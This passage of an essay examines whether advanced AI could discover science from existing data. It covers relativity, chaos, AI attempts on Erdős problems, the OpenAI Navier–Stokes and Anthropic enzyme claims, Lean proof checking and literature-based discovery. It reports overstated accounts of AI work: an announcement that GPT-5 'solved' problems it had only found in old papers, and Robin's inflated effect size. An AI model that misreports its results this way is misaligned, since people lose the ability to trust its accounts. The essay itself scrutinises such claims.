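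The downward acceleration could have many causes. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of metres away. To check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the viewer would have to detect the slight increase in pull as the apple gets closer to the Earth. Over a one-metre fall, that increase changes the apple's position by about 50 nanometres.

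General relativity is harder still to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are roughly GM/(Rc²), where M and R are now the mass and radius of the Earth. This is about 7 parts in 10 billion, or 0.7 nanometres on a one-metre fall. If a camera fits two metres into 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers one millimetre, which is more than a million times larger than the correction.

With a difference of 0.7 nanometres and an error of one millimetre, the formula used for Mercury gives about a third of a trillionth of a bit of evidence per measurement. Doubling the odds in favour of Einstein would take nearly three trillion independent measurements, or about 3,000 years of video at 30 frames a second. Software that located the apple to a hundredth of a pixel would cut this to about four months. But averaging removes only random errors, and a steady draught or a lens that distorts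 every frame identically would leave an error far larger than 0.7 nanometres however long the camera ran. A viewer who didn't know the Earth's exact mass would also mistake most of the relativistic correction for slightly stronger Newtonian gravity.

When the predictions of two theories differ by much less than the measurement error, the data fit both equally well, and more intelligence would not help tell them apart using those data. Someone has to build an instrument with a smaller error or find a case where the predictions differ by more. Mercury was such a case because it orbits close to the Sun and the tiny drift in its orbit adds up over hundreds of revolutions.

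### How far simplicity can fill the gap

When measurements can't distinguish two theories, a reasoner can still prefer the simpler one, and physicists do this successfully. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance then supposed to carry light waves, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink just enough to hide it. In 1905 Einstein's special theory of relativity did without the ether. Lorentz's completed theory predicts the same results in such experiments, so physicists preferred Einstein's largely because it explained them with fewer assumptions.

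For a falling apple, however, the simplest adequate theory is that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate, which requires neither an unseen planet nor curved space. Some commenters replied to titotal that Newton's theory only looks simpler because people learn it first, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equation just as short. The exchange ended in partial agreement. General relativity is a natural next step for someone with strong evidence for special relativity, but a viewer with three frames of an apple has no such evidence.

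Another commenter found a problem in how the ideal reasoner measures simplicity. A program that reproduces the video has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the laws of physics, and the laws take up much less of the program than the rest. A program with the wrong laws could therefore be shorter overall if those laws made the rest easier to describe. titotal's own pictures illustrate this. titotal invited readers to work out general relativity from images of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

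Yudkowsky's claim is easiest to defend if it means only that general relativity would appear somewhere on a long list of possible theories. A superintelligence that had explored geometry for its own sake might well write the equations down. But titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's law. An engineer who wants to use a theory has to know which one on the list is true. Another reply, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, argues that a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else.

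### What Einstein had besides data

Einstein reused a great deal of earlier work. James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, had led him to special relativity. Precise experiments had shown that objects of different materials fall at the same rate, which suggested to him that someone in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. The accelerating spaceship that titotal offers as a rival to gravity is close to the idea Einstein started from in 1907. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him learn to use it.

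Einstein still needed eight years. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. He and another friend, Michele Besso, worked out what it predicted for Mercury and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43, but Einstein kept the theory for two more years. His notebooks show that he had considered equations very close to the right ones in 1912 and rejected them because he misunderstood what they implied.

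This history is good evidence for the existing-data claim. The observations were available, one person found the theory without commissioning an experiment, and much of the delay came from reasoning mistakes that a superintelligence might have avoided. It could perhaps have done the work in days, but it would have needed the physics journals of 1907, which contained the results of two centuries of measurement.

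Einstein also had a sense of what to look for. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that he had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, which is generalising from many observations. He could not have deduced the theory's starting assumptions either, since deduction only works out what follows from assumptions. Zahavy calls the missing step abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and considers large language models structurally incapable of it. The writer Ian Leslie adds that Einstein was convinced the universe is a unified whole, which led him to look for explanations that the data alone did not suggest. Even if Zahavy is right about language models, a superintelligence could be a different kind of system.

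Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, proposed testing this by training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the test to other scientific breakthroughs.

Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes a language model trained on text from before 1900. Its developer gave it evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually imitated the style of old physics books. Another team's model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could answer some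 questions about the 1950s, probably because later text had slipped into its training data. Such leaks would make a success hard to trust. The failures are also weak evidence about superintelligence, since these were experimental models with few old texts to learn from.

Another experiment had no shortage of data. Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave a model the orbits in many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. 张 reports that the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Other programs have done much better on similar problems. One by Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu recovered all 100 of the physics formulas they tried, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* They had generated the program's data from those formulas, so each formula could be found from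 the data. An AI would likewise have to see objects behaving as relativity describes to discover Einstein's equation, according to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?*

### When the right laws are not enough

An AI that had the correct laws would still have to calculate what they imply. Physicists have known the basic equation for atoms and molecules since 1926, but the general method of solving it quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of particles grows. An exact description of n particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore rely on approximations, and they often have to test them against experiments to find out where they fail.

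Nielsen calls the laws of flowing liquids emergent, meaning they describe regular behaviour of the whole that isn't apparent in the equation for the parts. He regards finding such laws as scientific discovery, not just engineering. He expects that existing theories contain many more of them and that a superintelligence will eventually find many. If so, an AI could discover new phenomena by calculation alone, and some might be useful to an inventor.

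In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to work through every step. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so complicated that nobody has found a quicker way to predict them than running the rule. Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong.

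That network was small. Wolfram's general principle, that most complicated processes are equally hard to shortcut, is a conjecture. He also says that every irreducible process contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that are easy to predict, and that science has mostly advanced by finding them. An inventor can choose to work inside these pockets, as Yudkowsky's AI does when it designs proteins that fold predictably. An AI that had to deal with a human body or the weather would have less choice.

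In chaotic systems, such as Amodei's three bodies under gravity, the main obstacle to prediction is imprecise measurement rather than computing power. Heninger (2023) analysed a pinball bouncing between three disks, which follows simple geometric rules. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks (5¹² ≈ 240 million). Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that quantum physics rules out perfect precision, so no amount of intelligence could remove the limit. A player with flippers can keep the ball on course through small corrections, without forecasting the twelfth bounce, but has to keep watching the ball. An AI that steered a chaotic process this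 way would likewise need new measurements throughout.

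## Open mathematical problems: discovery without experiments

Mathematicians never have to wait for a measurement. Whether a statement about whole numbers is true depends only on definitions and basic assumptions, called axioms, that anyone can look up. In the speed-up formula, thinking therefore takes up almost all of the time. This makes mathematics the fairest test of how far thought alone can go, and AI companies have run that test many times since 2025.

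### How RSA came out of old number theory

Mathematics sometimes produces a technology directly. Nielsen's example of an invention made by reasoning is public-key cryptography, which became practical with RSA, a method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in the 1970s.

Suppose Alice wants anyone to be able to send her a secret number. She picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. Then she finds two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20, such as 3 and 7. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret.

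To send Alice the number 4, Bob raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder is 31, and he sends that. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out Alice's secret 7. But if the primes have several hundred digits each, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product with an ordinary computer, even though it can multiply them in an instant.

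In the 1760s Leonhard Euler published the theorem that guarantees RSA decryption returns the original number. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that multiplying two primes is far easier than recovering them from the product. The ingredients of RSA were therefore in print for about a century before anyone combined them. This strongly supports the claim that inventions can come from recombining what people already know.

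Finding the question seems to have been harder than answering it. By 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ had argued that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but he had no practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who knew number theory, heard about the problem and reportedly found what is essentially the RSA encryption method in one evening. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. An AI that knew Euler's theorem could probably have given the same answer to anyone who described the problem.

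A request in 1800 would have been much less useful. Nobody then had a machine that could do arithmetic on numbers with hundreds of digits, and RSA is unsafe with short numbers. Jevons thought nobody but himself would ever know the two factors of his ten-digit example, but a mathematician found them within a few decades. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. Cryptographers trust RSA largely because so many people have failed to find a fast way to factor large numbers. An AI in 1800 could have deduced how RSA works, but it could not have deduced that all these attempts would fail.

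### Ten solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". When he listed a problem as open on his site, he meant only that he did not know of a solution.

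Finding a forgotten answer is still useful. The person who needed it can stop working on the problem, and referees may have checked the proof years ago. Answers get lost when the author uses unfamiliar terms or proves the result as a minor step towards something else. But the person who wrote the old paper did the inventing. GPT-5's ten finds are evidence that it searches well, not that it can solve a problem nobody has solved.

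Some newer results lie between retrieval and invention. Scientific American reported that mathematicians studying one by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found that its key step recombined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

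### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

AI companies tend to announce only the problems their models solve, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test for Epoch AI that avoids this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, that he considered among the most interesting and difficult on his site. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal.

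Five models each had one attempt at every problem, limited to $300 in computing costs and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At that rate, each solution by Astra costs about $10,000.

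Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried and two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at 56 other problems all failed.

One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fixed fraction, some large enough set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. One of its two solutions took 27 hours and cost $405, which was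 over the limit for the official score.

This is close to what the "just ask" argument describes. The problem had been open for 95 years, and the AI answered it the next day using only existing knowledge. But the other 63 problems are just as much a part of the result, and nobody could have predicted which requests would succeed.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions did not have to meet the $300 limit, so the total can't be compared directly with the five models' scores.

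### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they claim solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation. If every claim is right, the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

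OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later versions corrected errors that had invalidated the conclusions of other manuscripts. About 42 per cent of the main results have a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

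OpenAI also did not publish the prompts it used. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told reporters to treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single request as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results. His caution matters here because the "just ask" argument is about making a single request.

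### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had claimed a much more famous result. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven "Millennium Prize" problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI says it proved that a flow can break down if a smooth outside force drives it. The institute's official wording allows such a force, though mathematicians particularly want to know what happens without one.

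OpenAI's system used as many as 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours, and the work cost millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A single agent would need up to a century to do that much work. OpenAI had assigned the system all six unsolved prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said the company had not expected it to solve any.

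It is hard to know how much of the answer came from thought alone. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that people had already solved two of the problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related questions, using OpenAI's software. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's drafts, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

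By late September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They later found that the written version doesn't fully match the computer-checked one. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, that the flow breaks down even with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had reported checking it by late November. On the same day Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Hours later, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without using AI. Experts are still examining that proof. Masullo had shared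 his work with other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it up, so if his proof is correct, a person may have reached the answer before the AI did.

### Searching for a proof

A mathematician needs no laboratory but still has to choose among an enormous number of possible arguments. If a proof has 30 steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. A reasoner with enough judgement to narrow each choice to two would have about a billion (2³⁰) left, which a computer can search. Greater intelligence can therefore save far more work than greater speed. But a problem that needs 300 steps would leave even this reasoner with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences. Some conjectures may also be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms, so the search would never end.

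Some problems have stayed open because too few people were willing to work on them. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is half of another prize problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", mathematicians would have finished the work by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself would remove that kind of shortage.

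Witten thinks the other half of the problem is much further off because nobody has laid comparable groundwork. If he is right, AI systems will for now do best where people have already laid that groundwork. A superintelligence might lay its own, but these results come from weaker systems and can't show whether it would.

### Checking the answer

Experts traditionally check a proof by reading it. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems, two or three experts to each. At two reviews per manuscript, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reviews, and many are hard to follow. Checking then becomes the bottleneck. If a proof takes two years to find and six months to check, an AI that finds it instantly makes the whole process only five times faster.

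Computers can do much of the checking. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement and a proof detailed enough for a computer to verify every step. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow, so nobody has to trust the author. Epoch AI's test added a program called Comparator, which confirms that the submission proves exactly the required statement and that its author has not changed a definition or added an assumption.

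Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an advanced theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Some of the models that scored zero in Epoch AI's test may therefore have found correct arguments that they could not translate into Lean within the budget.

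When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the statement in the file follows from Lean's axioms, but it can't certify that this is the statement mathematicians meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgot this could prove a statement that looks like the original problem but is easier to prove. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, although *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of one AI release in which these made up only a small fraction of the full proof.

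People also have to compare the Lean proof with the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge did so for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found several mismatches. In one step, the written argument uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) where the Lean result uses five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the written proof.

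Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs within a day or so, and it passed. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain it was correct. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that about a week after the announcement, no outsider had reported confirming that the statement at the top of the file correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

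Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, which a certificate doesn't do. Buckmaster expects that a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations would lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. A bare proof that flows can break down doesn't give engineers those models. This is less of a problem for the "just ask" argument than for mathematicians, because an AI could use its own proofs in further work without explaining them to anyone.

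### Beyond mathematics

These successes should carry over best to inventions that are themselves mathematical. One example is a fast way to factor large numbers, which would be dangerous because it would break much of the encryption, such as RSA, that protects banks and websites. Finding one would need no laboratory, and anyone could check its answers by multiplying the factors together. AI systems already work on related questions. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Astra has produced results in lattice cryptography, the source of several proposed replacements for RSA. Software fits only partly, because tests are quick but seldom give the certainty of a proof.

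Physical inventions are different because a proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions. The Navier–Stokes equations treat water as a continuous substance whose speed can become infinite, which never happens in real water, because it is made of molecules. Lean can check the reasoning from the equations, but someone has to measure real water to find out where the equations stop applying. Even a correct theorem about physics may have little practical effect. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory's predictions.

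People disagree about what mathematical ability implies for AI in general. Yudkowsky regards the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI, and he compared its proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI takes his view seriously but suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

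Even if the intelligence does carry over to experimental science, failed attempts there would take longer. Astra's 172 fruitless attempts used money and computer time, but each ended within days. If each had been a two-week experiment on living cells, and every experiment had depended on the one before, together they would have taken more than six and a half years.

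## Links hidden in published papers: from fish oil to AI research assistants

If published experiments would suggest a new treatment once someone combined their results, an AI could find that treatment by reading. This is the recombination claim applied to medicine, and people were testing it decades before language models existed.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome. In people with this condition, small arteries in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb.

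*EpiphaNet*, an article about a later software tool based on Swanson's ideas, explains how his argument joined two sets of papers. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal, which would make it harder for blood to flow through narrow vessels. Other papers, which didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

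If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, then A may affect C. Swanson used 25 articles about fish oil and the blood, and 34 about similar blood changes and Raynaud's. Citations did not lead from one group to the other, and nobody had published the idea that connects them. Swanson called such ideas "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. Researchers now call the search for them literature-based discovery.

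Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned patients to take twelve fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. The researchers then exposed the patients' hands to cold. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which isn't caused by another disease, five of the eleven taking fish oil no longer had an attack, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

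Swanson wrote that the trial supported his main point, that connecting separate bodies of research can yield new knowledge. It does, although the result is modest. The trial had so few patients that luck could explain part of the difference, and doctors still mostly treat Raynaud's with other drugs. The Albany researchers may also have reached the idea independently, since they gave their own reason for trying fish oil, its effect on blood vessels when tissue is short of oxygen.

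Swanson's reading gave him a candidate treatment and a reason to expect it to work, but only a trial in patients could show whether it did, how large the effect was and which form of the condition it helped. The trial was unusually easy to arrange because fish oil was already sold as a food supplement. The researchers could give it to patients within about two years of Swanson's paper, whereas a new drug would first have needed a manufacturing process and years of safety tests.

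In 1988 Swanson published a second case, in which eleven separate connections suggested that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. Two trials in 1996 gave conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks fell by 42 per cent with magnesium and 16 per cent with a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium did no better than a placebo. The connections Swanson found were enough to justify a trial, but not to predict its result.

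### A thousand candidates ahead of the right one

Swanson's success can make the method look easier than it is, because his published argument includes only the link that worked. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated version of the search, in which a program started from a disease and listed everything connected to it through shared terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium ranked 166th on the list for migraine. A more sophisticated statistic ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The article adds that Swanson had not made his own discoveries through this kind of open-ended search.

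If doctors had worked down the first list, testing each candidate on 32 patients, they would have needed 32,800 patients to complete the fish-oil trial. Better judgement about which links matter would therefore save a great deal of experimental work. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a program to discard unhelpful linking terms. The crudest version ranked fish oil 141st and the best ranked it 45th, which would reduce the number of patients from about 4,500 to 1,440.

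These programs mostly counted which terms appeared together. A language model can also take account of the claims in the papers, for instance whether a substance thickens or thins the blood, and at what dose. A superintelligence should do far better still. But the researchers who improved the rankings already knew the answer was fish oil. An AI looking for an unknown treatment wouldn't know the answer in advance, so it would need experiments to test its ranking.

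### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some pieces of DNA that live inside bacteria, called cf-PICIs, build their own shells but cannot make tails. Co-Scientist had to explain how cf-PICIs that were nearly identical had reached so many different species of bacteria.

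José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had already answered the question in the laboratory but had not published the result. They had found that cf-PICIs attach their shells to tails from phages that infect different species, and that each type of tail lets the cf-PICIs enter a different set of bacteria. Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the scientists chose a question they had already answered because checking a new answer might have taken years.

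According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the experiments had confirmed the one it ranked first. Costa called that hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results" that his team had taken several years to reach.

Critics pointed out that much of the answer was already in print. Two years earlier, Penadés and others had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), whose title states half of the solution. The paper also reported that these islands (cf-PICIs) occur in two very different groups of bacteria. The new finding in He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) was that the tails can come from phages of unrelated species.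 Penadés himself has said that everything the system needed was already published, in separate pieces.

This makes the test weak evidence that an AI can think of something wholly new, but good evidence for the recombination claim, which is about combining such separate pieces. The Imperial team knew its own 2023 paper better than anyone, but it had assumed that the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and it needed experiments to discover otherwise. The AI may have succeeded partly because it did not share that assumption.

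Comparing two days with several years still exaggerates the gain. Penadés's group began studying these elements in about 2015, and much of its work went into finding out that they existed and lacked tails. The AI received those facts as reading material, along with a well-chosen question from people who already knew that it had an answer. Even a correct hypothesis would have remained a guess without the Imperial team's experiments.

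Google's other tests had similar limits. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. It also proposed drug targets for liver scarring to Gary Peltz of Stanford University, and drugs aimed at some of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz said he had prepared the request carefully, specifying the area of biology and the experimental method. He added that researchers usually have to go back and forth with an AI to refine the question.

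At first, outsiders could not easily reproduce these results. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told Horizons that the system used so much computing power that scientists would have to work with Google to do so. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published its research on the system in *Nature* and announced a version for individual researchers. If these researchers report their failures as well as their successes, we will have a much better idea of how often the system's hypotheses are right.

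### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that also analyses experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness (*Robin*, 2025).

Robin began with 151 papers and proposed ten ways the disease might cause damage. The one it ranked highest was a problem in a layer of cells at the back of the eye. Healthy cells in this layer swallow waste from the light-sensing cells next to them, but patients' cells do this less well. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs that might make the cells swallow more waste.

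FutureHouse's scientists tested five of the top suggestions on a standard laboratory line of human cells. They grew the cells until the dish was covered, left them for another week, and then added a drug. An hour later, they added tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Robin had suggested using real waste from light-sensing cells, but the scientists used beads because those were available.

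One of the five drugs, Y-27632, clearly helped. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK, which affects how cells move and change shape. The scientists gave the data to Robin, which suggested more drugs, and they tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

How much ripasudil helped is unclear. Robin's analysis found that it increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, a correction for background light, which they say was minimal, so it doesn't explain the gap. The comparison with Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the scientists used ripasudil at five times the concentration.

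They traced the first idea to a single paper Robin had read, which showed that Y-27632 helped weak cells from human donors swallow more. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. But according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had suggested using the drugs' effect on swallowing to treat the dry form. The reasoning resembles Swanson's. Y-27632 increases swallowing and the disease reduces it, so the drug might treat the disease.

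*Robin* describes the result as a new treatment that the system "identified and validated", but an experiment on cells in a dish can't show that a drug saves anyone's sight. Doctors would first have to check whether enough ripasudil reaches the back of the eye, and then follow patients long enough to see whether their vision declines more slowly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake an idea that is ready to test for a much broader discovery.

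Robin's developers give several examples of drugs whose new uses scientists could have found sooner. By 2010 scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works, which implied that it could protect hearing. They discovered that it does ten years later, by testing large numbers of drugs without a theory about which would help. Ketamine took 22 years to go from the first relevant findings to its use against depression. These delays suggest that the literature contains more treatments that no one has noticed. But the developers chose these examples knowing that the drugs had worked. A fair count would also include drugs that looked equally promising on paper and then failed.

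### The enzyme dispute

The discovery Anthropic claimed in September 2026 began with raw data rather than papers. The company asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed thousands of candidates to 20. The agents' combined running time was more than two years.

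One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART, and its human scientists began testing it in the laboratory. They don't yet know what it does, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

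A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that they had found the associated RNA molecules and protein more than a year earlier. None of this was published. But the group had regularly used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared its main findings with Claude in the process. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes.

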